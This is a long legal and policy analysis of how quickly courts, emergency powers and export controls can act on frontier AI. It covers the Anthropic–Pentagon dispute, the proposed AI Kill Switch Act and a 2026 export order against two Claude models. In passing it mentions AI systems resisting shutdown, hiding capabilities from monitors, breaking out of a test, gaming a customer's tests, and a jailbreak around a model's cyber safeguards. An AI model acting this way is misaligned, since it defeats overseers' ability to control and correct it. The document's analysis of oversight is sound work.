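Harm is irreparable if money paid later could not make up for it. Losing customers' trust can qualify, but a fine that the government could refund usually does not. Under *Trump v. CASA*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2025, an injunction can generally protect only the people who sued. Others affected by the same government order have to bring their own case, join a class action, or hope that a judge sets the whole order aside.

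The losing side can ask an appeals court, and then the Supreme Court, to suspend the injunction. The justices handle these requests on their emergency docket, usually within weeks, after short written arguments and without a hearing. Critics object that the justices decide important questions with little briefing and often without giving reasons. In July 2025 the Court let the Trump administration go ahead with dismissing nearly 1,400 Education Department employees without explaining why. Nine days later it told lower courts that its interim orders should guide them in similar cases, though unexplained orders are hard to apply to other cases.

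Justice Brett Kavanaugh has defended brief orders by arguing that a detailed opinion written in haste could lock the Court into a premature view. That is a good argument against long opinions, but a paragraph naming the legal ground would carry much less risk. For AI, the interim ruling may also be the only one that matters. If a judge suspends a one-year restriction for its first 11 months, the restriction will be in force for only one month even if the government wins the case.

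### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 two courts reviewed the same action against Anthropic unusually quickly and reached opposite conclusions. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had been using Anthropic's Claude under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

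The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what happened next. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. More than an hour before that deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and similar users. Hegseth then announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, and he barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. No other American company has received one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

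Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that the two statutes Hegseth used led to different courts. Anthropic challenged one designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's public orders, before Judge Rita Lin in California. The other statute sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. It told the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive one of the Pentagon's written determinations, dated 3 March, until 19 March, ten days after suing (Anthropic, 2026).

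| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 27 February |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in both courts | 10 |
| 26 March | Lin grants a preliminary injunction | 27 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces its Mythos model | 39 |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the other designation | 40 |
| 19 May | D.C. Circuit hears oral argument | 81 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 102 |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic | 181 |
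| 25 September | D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon | 210 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case | 228 |

Between the announcement and the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the time horizon would have nearly quadrupled at METR's latest rate, or doubled at the older one. By November, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Wang's (2026) *Anthropic v. Hegseth and DOD at the D.C. Circuit* notes that at the May hearing the judges discussed how hard it is to give a static ruling on a technology that keeps changing.

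The case still mattered after the new models appeared because the dispute was about whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic, whichever model it supplied. The new models also added evidence. After Anthropic announced Mythos, officials discussed using it in sensitive work, and Lin found no explanation for why they would do so if they considered the company an intolerable risk.

The government argued that Anthropic's refusal was a contract position, not protected speech, and that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if the company had refused in silence. It feared that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral and policy judgements into a future version of Claude. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations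 if it reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

Lin agreed with Anthropic that the government was punishing the company for criticism, had given it no chance to respond first, and was misusing a law against sabotage. She found that once Claude is running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it off, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. On 4 March, the day after the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator had emailed Anthropic about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

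The quick proceedings in California also forced the government to explain its decision. On 17 March that negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A second declaration, made by the day of the hearing on 24 March, omitted this claim and discussed only the risk from updates. Within a month of the designation, a court had tested the government's main reason for it and the government had changed that reason.

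The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to national security. When the judges refused to suspend the designation in April, they set a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust might be enough to justify the designation (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The same two formed the majority in September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

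The courts disagreed partly because the statutes are worded differently. The one before Lin concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the one before the D.C. Circuit covers manipulation by "any person". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. But the courts also disagreed about the Constitution. Lin found violations of free speech and due process, and the D.C. Circuit found neither.

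Wanting a supplier that sets no conditions is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, which Lin's ruling allows, but a much weaker reason to forbid a contractor from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

Lin's final ruling came six months after Trump's order, on the day the phase-out was due to end. Without the preliminary injunction, Anthropic would have won just as the last agencies finished removing Claude. Even the injunction came too late to prevent some damage. The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the first week of March, and one of the company's partners had switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

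More than nine months after the designation, the dispute is unresolved. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the wider ban on contractors. Anthropic argues that the D.C. Circuit's decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government's appeal against Lin's injunction has been on hold since April.

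### When the dispute ends first

A US court can decide only a live dispute. If the government withdraws an order, or the order expires, the case usually becomes moot, and the judge dismisses it without ruling on whether the order was lawful. In 2017 the Supreme Court agreed to review Trump's second travel ban, which suspended entry from several countries for 90 days. The 90 days ran out about two weeks before the scheduled argument, so the Court cancelled it and threw out a lower court's ruling against the ban, without deciding whether the ban was legal.

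A government that expects to lose could avoid a ruling by withdrawing an order just before judgment and issuing a similar one later. Judges therefore let a case continue when a defendant voluntarily stops the challenged conduct, unless it is "absolutely clear" that the conduct will not recur. Judge Lin applied this test in August and did not accept that the government had stopped for good, because it was still defending its actions against Anthropic and had declined to agree to an injunction.

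Judges can also rule on an order that has already ended if orders of that kind end too soon for full review and the same plaintiff can reasonably expect to face another. The Supreme Court held in *Kingdomware* (2016) that two years was too short for full review, so almost any order about a particular frontier model would meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet. Anthropic might point to a pattern, since a June 2026 export order, which also led to a lawsuit, made it withdraw two models worldwide (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), one of them three days after its launch (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, 2026). A small developer harmed once by a rule that the agency then repealed may have no such pattern to show. The AI Diffusion Rule lasted 120 days, so a company that sued on the first day might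 have obtained an interim ruling but almost certainly not a final one.

Courts can usually still hear a claim for money after the challenged order or practice ends, because the loss remains. If an agency's screening software wrongly rejected a disabled claimant, the claimant could still seek the missing payments after the agency replaced the software. But the federal government is immune from many claims for damages, so a company that loses customers because of an unlawful order may never recover the money.

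### What the end of *Chevron* changes

From 1984, a judge who found a statute ambiguous had to accept the responsible agency's reading if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can take the agency's expertise into account.

This makes AI rules riskier, because many of them would have to rest on statutes that Congress wrote before modern AI existed. An agency could spend years on a rule and then lose because a judge reads one old phrase differently. A cautious agency may write a narrower rule, issue nonbinding guidance, or wait for Congress, and all three choices delay binding requirements.

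*Loper Bright* also makes it harder for agencies to update rules. Under *Chevron*, an agency could revise its reading of an ambiguous law as technology changed, even after a court had accepted the old one. Now a court's reading stands until a higher court or Congress changes it. The Federal Communications Commission imposed strict telecommunications rules on broadband in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024. In January 2025 a federal appeals court relied on *Loper Bright* to hold that the statute did not allow them. Internet providers no longer have to prepare for a reversal with each new president, but the commission cannot return to those rules even if the market changes.

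Three days after *Loper Bright*, the Court ruled in *Corner Post* that the six-year limit for challenging a federal rule starts when the rule first harms the challenger. An AI company founded in 2034 could therefore challenge a 2027 rule that others had treated as settled.

Congress can reduce these risks by expressly letting an agency define a term. If a frontier AI law told the regulator to decide which models count as "frontier", the regulator could replace an outdated compute threshold. Judges would mainly check that it had stayed within its powers and reasoned sensibly. They also still defer to agencies on many questions of fact, such as whether tests show that a model is dangerous.

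### Old law and new technology

A court can apply existing law to a new technology as soon as someone with standing sues, without waiting for a legislature to pass an AI law. Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities whose Medicaid funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a proprietary algorithm. She could no longer stay in her family home. The court held that the system violated due process, a constitutional guarantee that predates computers, because nobody had disclosed which factors the algorithm used or given her an individual reason for the cut.

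The same principle would apply to a far more capable model because it concerns what the government owes the person, not how the software works. But people can invoke it only if they know an algorithm treated them unfairly. Katyal warns that they may never find out, and that companies can hide how the algorithm works as a trade secret. Many of the government's constitutional duties also don't apply to private companies.

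Precedent develops much more slowly. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, so the law can differ from one courtroom to the next until an appeals court decides. In July 2023, eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, authors sued Meta for training AI on their books without permission. The judge applied existing copyright law and ruled for Meta in June 2025, but stressed that other authors with better evidence might win. By then, Meta had gone from the first generation of its Llama models to the fourth. The authors have asked for permission to appeal, pointing out that other judges have ruled differently (Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*).

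Settlements can postpone an answer further. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a similar lawsuit over pirated books, after a judge ruled that training on books could be fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Authors received compensation much sooner than a full appeal would have allowed, but no appeals court reviewed the judge's ruling on training.

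## What can emergency powers do about AI, and what are their dangers?

An emergency power is legal authority that officials can use only after they declare or find an emergency. It can cut the decision lag from years to hours, because the executive acts first and explains itself later. Most of American presidents' existing emergency powers fit AI badly, because Congress wrote them with foreign enemies and wartime factories in mind. Legislators in Washington and officials in California have therefore proposed new powers to shut down dangerous AI systems.

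### How a US emergency begins and ends

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president declares an emergency by signing a proclamation or executive order, sending it to Congress and publishing it. The Act doesn't define "emergency". A declaration lets the president use powers in more than a hundred other statutes, but he must name the ones he intends to use.

An emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a renewal notice and sends it to Congress in the 90 days before the anniversary. Congress doesn't have to vote on the renewal. The Act requires both chambers to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency, but they have mostly ignored this duty. At first, a majority in each chamber could end an emergency without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that this kind of congressional veto was unconstitutional, and since 1985 Congress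 has needed a resolution that the president can veto to end an emergency.

Congress has ended one emergency by resolution, the COVID-19 emergency. President Biden signed that resolution in April 2023, about a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself. In 2019 both chambers voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress could not override him.

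About 50 US national emergencies are in force, and on average they have lasted more than a decade. The oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979. Most support sanctions on foreigners, so the total exaggerates how much of American life depends on emergency powers. But an emergency can also replace legislation. In August 2001, when the statute behind US export controls was about to expire, President George W. Bush declared an emergency to keep the controls in place. Congress took 17 years to pass a permanent replacement, and presidents kept renewing the emergency after that.

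### Sanctions powers and the tariff ruling

Presidents most often declare emergencies to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The Act lets them block transactions involving foreign countries or their citizens if they find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. A president could use it to stop foreign customers from renting American AI chips through the cloud, or to stop Americans from dealing with a Chinese developer. The Act would be of little use if an American company's model escaped from a data centre in Ohio and attacked American hospitals, because the threat would not come from abroad.

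Congress also exempted "informational materials", such as books and films, from the Act. In 2020 judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban the video app TikTok. An AI developer would probably argue that the exemption covers a model's answers, or weights that anyone can download.

In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. Trump had relied on the Act's power to "regulate" imports. Three of the six justices also invoked the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress before the executive can claim powers of vast economic importance. The ruling left presidents free to prohibit foreign transactions, but made it much riskier to base a new regulatory system on one general verb. A president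 who tried to license frontier models by "regulating" their foreign users would face that risk.

Declaring an emergency doesn't guarantee fast action. In August 2023 President Biden declared one over China's progress in semiconductors, quantum computing and AI, to restrict American investment there. The Treasury took public comments on two drafts, and its rule took effect in January 2025, almost 17 months after the declaration.

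Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 looks more like an off switch, because it lets a president shut down certain electronic devices in a national emergency, possibly including computers and servers. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) reviewed this law and many others in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. They think a president is unlikely to use Section 606(c) for AI, and they concluded that the government could not build a complete system for tracking and licensing frontier models without new legislation.

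### The Defense Production Act

Most uses of the Defense Production Act, a temporary statute from the Korean War that Congress has repeatedly extended, do not require a declared emergency. The president's action only has to serve "national defense", a term Congress has widened to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

Title VII of the Act lets the government demand information from companies. Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 used it to make developers report on their training of the most powerful models, their protection of the weights, and the results of safety tests. The Commerce Department began requiring reports by 29 January 2024, three months after the order. Bullock and colleagues note that the department had previously last surveyed the American AI industry under the Act in 1994.

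This was a fast way to shorten the government's recognition lag, but it did little to shorten the public's. By July 2024 the department had published almost no details of what companies had to report. Some Republicans objected that the Act concerns production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues found that argument legally doubtful, and at that point nobody had sued. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, which he could do without Congress.

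Title I is far more coercive. It lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', require companies to accept contracts, and allocate materials and services. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act as part of the Pentagon's February 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two possible demands. If the Pentagon wanted the existing Claude without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that it was buying the same product on different terms. Retraining Claude to remove its safeguards would look much more like forcing Anthropic to make a new product, which the Act doesn't clearly allow. Forced retraining might also violate Anthropic's freedom of speech.

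Hegseth chose to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead. Rozenshtein points out that it is hard to argue that a company's technology is both a security risk and so essential that the government must compel its supply. But a threat can change a company's behaviour even when the legal case is weak, and a court has little to review until there is an order. The public learned of this threat because Anthropic resisted, and a company that gave in quietly might leave no record for anyone to question.

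The Defense Production Act is better suited to obtaining AI than to stopping it. A president might try to halt a training run by allocating the developer's chips to military work, but courts have hardly tested the power to allocate.

### Britain's thirty-day limit

The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers broader powers than either American statute, but for a much shorter time. Emergency regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. To make them, ministers must be satisfied that serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security is happening or about to happen, that the need is urgent, and that existing law might be too slow or too weak. An AI-driven attack that cut off hospitals' electricity would easily meet these conditions, but a worrying test result on an unreleased model probably would not.

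Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them, and even approved regulations expire after 30 days. Ministers can issue new ones, but these need another vote. At METR's latest rate, the time horizon grows about 1.2-fold in 30 days and tenfold in the year before an American emergency first comes up for renewal.

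No government has ever used the emergency powers in the 2004 Act. When COVID-19 arrived, ministers had an easier option in a 1984 public health law. They imposed England's first lockdown under that law on 26 March 2020, and the House of Commons did not vote on the regulations until 4 May. The 2004 Act's safeguards made no difference because nothing obliged ministers to use it. A well-designed emergency power for AI could be just as irrelevant if officials can use export controls or procurement law instead.

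### Theories of emergency rule

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a stricter system in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). After a terrorist attack, the executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two months. The next two-month extension would need 60% of the vote, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. A president's own party could not prolong an emergency for long without opposition votes.

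Two months is a sensible interval between votes on an AI emergency. The time horizon grows about 1.5-fold in that time at METR's latest rate, so legislators would still be voting on roughly the models that had caused the alarm. The rising majorities needed to extend the emergency are harder to defend. After about six and a half months, 21 senators could end it, even if the danger had grown because more developers could now build similar models. Ackerman's timetable lets Congress replace emergency measures with an ordinary law when members agree. If they disagreed as they have about frontier AI, opponents of any regulation would only have to wait for the emergency measures to lapse.

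Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that judges and legislators should largely defer to the executive in an emergency, because the executive knows more and can act faster. They doubt that emergency powers usually become permanent. They add in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that politics and public opinion restrain presidents more than law does.

Posner and Vermeule are right about the executive's speed. But in a war the executive has intelligence agencies that the courts lack, whereas much of the best information about a frontier model belongs to the company that built it. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic is another reason to be wary of deferring to the executive, because the government changed its main reason for the designation once it had to defend it in court. Posner and Vermeule could answer that the D.C. Circuit later upheld the designation,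 and that judges bear no responsibility for a military operation that fails. Their trust in politics to restrain the president is less convincing while the president cannot run again.

Oren Gross is more worried about what happens afterwards. *Chaos and Rules* (2003) warns that governments and the public get used to exceptional powers, until the exception becomes the starting point for the next one. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Extending it required a vote of parliament, but parliament approved six extensions and then put several of the powers into ordinary law in October 2017.

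Gross suggests that officials facing a catastrophe should sometimes break the law openly, then ask the public to approve or punish what they did. This might work for a single drastic act, such as cutting power to a data centre during an attack, but it would not work for months of control over which models companies can release. It also depends on officials admitting that they broke the law.

All of these writers had violent crises in mind, and AI is a different kind of problem. A company can cut off an escaped agent, repair the hole it used and warn the victims within days or weeks, but the capability behind the incident remains, and competitors soon match it. If officials declare an emergency because AI can write malware, they will have an equally good reason to renew it every year. Trump's main tariff emergency had the same flaw, because he declared it over trade deficits that the United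 States had run every year since the 1970s.

Emergency powers therefore suit AI incidents much better than AI capabilities, which need ordinary law. An emergency order should end when the problem does, for example when an independent tester confirms that the developer has repaired its containment. It also needs a fixed expiry date, in case officials never agree that the problem is over.

### The proposed shutdown powers

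Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair in November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

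In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement. In September 2026 he ordered a new study that revived the idea (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting proposal, published on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

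| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations, as Newsom's office summarised them |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | "The state", with no official named |
| Evidence | A finding that a "covered incident" has occurred | An "emergency", with no definition given |
| Duration | No limit | No limit given |
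| Appeal | To the secretary within 48 hours, or to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days | None described |

The federal bill covers systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company sells access to them and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), an incident counts if a system

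- interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down,
- does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage,
- hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and could face fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The secretary's order must be proportionate, so it could restrict one user's access or shut down the whole system.

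The first appeal goes to the official who issued the order. The official has five days to answer, silence counts as refusal, and the order stays in force during the appeal. A company can go to the D.C. Circuit, but that court refused to suspend the Anthropic designation while it considered the case, and took 200 days to rule. The secretary must also report to Congress on each order, but the bill sets no deadline. Because the bill sets no expiry date and requires no vote, a shutdown could last until the secretary or a court ended it. The British Act and Ackerman's proposal both have stronger safeguards on this point.

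Besides the emergency power, California's recommendations call for ordinary legislation to require independent testing, set state safety standards, and authorize caps on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. Using ordinary law for this is sensible because AI research by AI is a continuing activity that needs rules lasting longer than a 30-day order. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). A California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, or immediately if two-thirds of each chamber voted to treat it as urgent.

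### Objections and the choice of trigger

Frazier and Klaassen (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The federal bill does name the official who would order a shutdown, but its trigger is too narrow in some cases and too broad in others.

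Lieu and Moran's kill switch bill is too narrow because the secretary can act only after an incident has occurred, although Lieu's office describes a power to shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents the bill as a solution to two recent cases, but it may cover neither. The Hugging Face breach began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast points out, although the secretary could argue that the test ended once the agent broke out. In the other case, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026 because researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards, but nobody had reported that the model itself had gone out of control.

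The bill's trigger is too broad because it covers an AI system that pursues an unintended goal even if nobody is harmed. A coding agent that passed a customer's tests without doing the work would arguably be in a "loss-of-control scenario" under the bill. The proportionality rule should prevent a total shutdown over something so minor, but the same official decides both whether the incident happened and what response is proportionate.

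That discretion is more worrying after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. An administration could use a minor incident to punish a company it disliked. It could also ignore a serious one, since the bill says only that the secretary "may" act and Trump dismisses the danger. Supporters have a good answer to the first concern: governments already improvise. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" in June. A statute that requires a finding, a proportionate response and a report to Congress gives a court more to examine than a threat does, but it does not help if officials refuse to act.

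Shutdowns would also hurt people who depend on the system. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the problem of business continuity, which also applies to a hospital or a benefits agency that has no staff left to do the work. The bill requires the secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether companies should have to be able to move customers to a backup or an earlier version. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that reliable controls would help companies sell AI for higher-stakes uses, just as brakes allow cars to go fast. His argument is plausible if companies test the controls. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* recommends live shutdown drills that record how long the process takes and what breaks.

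Drills cannot solve the problem of copied weights. If a developer has published a model's weights, or someone has stolen them, the developer can shut down its own service but cannot switch off copies on other people's computers.

A better trigger would let officials act on a credible risk before an attack happens, with limits that depend on the strength of the evidence. Suppose a three-day shutdown would cost users $300 million and would reliably prevent an attack costing $10 billion. The shutdown would be worth ordering once the chance of an attack exceeded 3%, but that chance would not justify closing the system for a year. Officials could act on preliminary evidence for a few days, then need an independent tester's confirmation to continue and a legislative vote to go beyond a month. The draft SAFE AI Act's standard of a "serious and immediate danger" would allow officials to act before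 the harm occurs, but they would still need to decide in advance which test results or observed behaviour would meet it.

Any trigger also depends on how soon officials hear about the problem. The AI Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days to report an incident after learning about it. California's SB 53 already requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Without a similar deadline in the federal bill, the secretary could have the power to shut down a system within hours but not learn for two weeks that a shutdown was needed.

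## How fast can a government act on AI without declaring an emergency?

In June 2026 the US government took two of the most capable AI models off the market three days after their launch, without a declared emergency, a new law or a new rule. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter, and that evening the company switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days. Journalists, members of Congress and a business that sued the government responded within that time, but there is no public evidence that any of them shortened the controls.

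### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned senior officials that Amazon researchers had found prompts that got Fable to give restricted information about cyberattacks. Officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then spoke in several calls, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday. It required the company to have a licence to let any foreign national, including its own employees, use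 either model, wherever that person was. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality when people logged in, so it cut off Americans too. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded that Fable stopped responding to him at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

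The recognition lag was therefore about two days, the decision lag about one day, and the effect lag less than five hours. At METR's latest rate, the time horizon would have grown by only about 12% over the full 18 days, so officials were still dealing with the models that had alarmed them.

On 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos for a list of American companies and federal agencies, more than 100 in all (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

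### The is-informed letter

In an is-informed letter, the Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department normally controls exports through published rules and lists, but a letter takes effect at once and without publication. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a broader public restriction. Lutnick's letter applied to every foreign person in the world, which was unprecedented.

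Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. The first regulates exports that could serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in such countries could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That is a good reason to keep the models out of those countries, but it doesn't explain why a Canadian engineer in San Francisco needed a licence. The risk that someone from a friendly country might pass on a model's answers doesn't explain it either, because an American could do the same, and the R Street Institute points out that nothing in the order prevented Americans from doing so.

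The second provision, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The department could once have used the more conventional method of putting model weights on its published control list. The AI Diffusion Rule would have created a category for them, but the department had abandoned that rule a year earlier.

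### Is using a model an export?

Customers send prompts over the internet and receive answers, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. The legality of the order therefore depends on whether the department was controlling the weights, the answers or only access to the model.

Rozenshtein explains that model weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would affect only the foreign employees who handle them, not ordinary customers.

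To reach customers inside the United States, the department relied on the deemed export rule, which treats a company's release of controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. The Harvard Law Review essay questions whether using Fable counts as a release. In 2016 the department explained that briefly seeing an item, or having potential access to it, does not reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover such use.

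The government's best reply rests on distillation, in which a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese developers extract its models' capabilities this way. If enough access lets someone copy much of what a model can do, access starts to look like a transfer of technology. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule exempts the version of a program that computers run, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is less convincing if distilling a frontier model is cheap, but the department has not publicly argued that it is.

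Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that explains how to build a hacking tool might count as technology. The theory could justify blocking particular answers. The department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest to justify withholding every answer, including those about tax returns. Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not mention particular outputs.

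No court ruled on any of these theories before the order ended.

### What the government and Anthropic said

David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, gave the fullest account from the government's side the day after the letter, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that gave access to the hacking abilities of Mythos. By his account, officials asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and he refused. The administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the fault. Sacks found the refusal strange because Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He denied any connection with the Pentagon's earlier designation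 of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

An administration official also told Axios that the government had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release before resorting to the letter. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes no document confirming this, but Politico, cited by Nolan, also reported that officials spent hours asking for cooperation.

Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The statement said this had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. A person familiar with the company told Fortune that officials had given Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable and had not previously told it of any national security threat. Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government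 had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

After two weeks of tests, Anthropic added that Fable had also, in one instance, written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which helps the government's case. But every model Anthropic tried, including much weaker ones, could do the same. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

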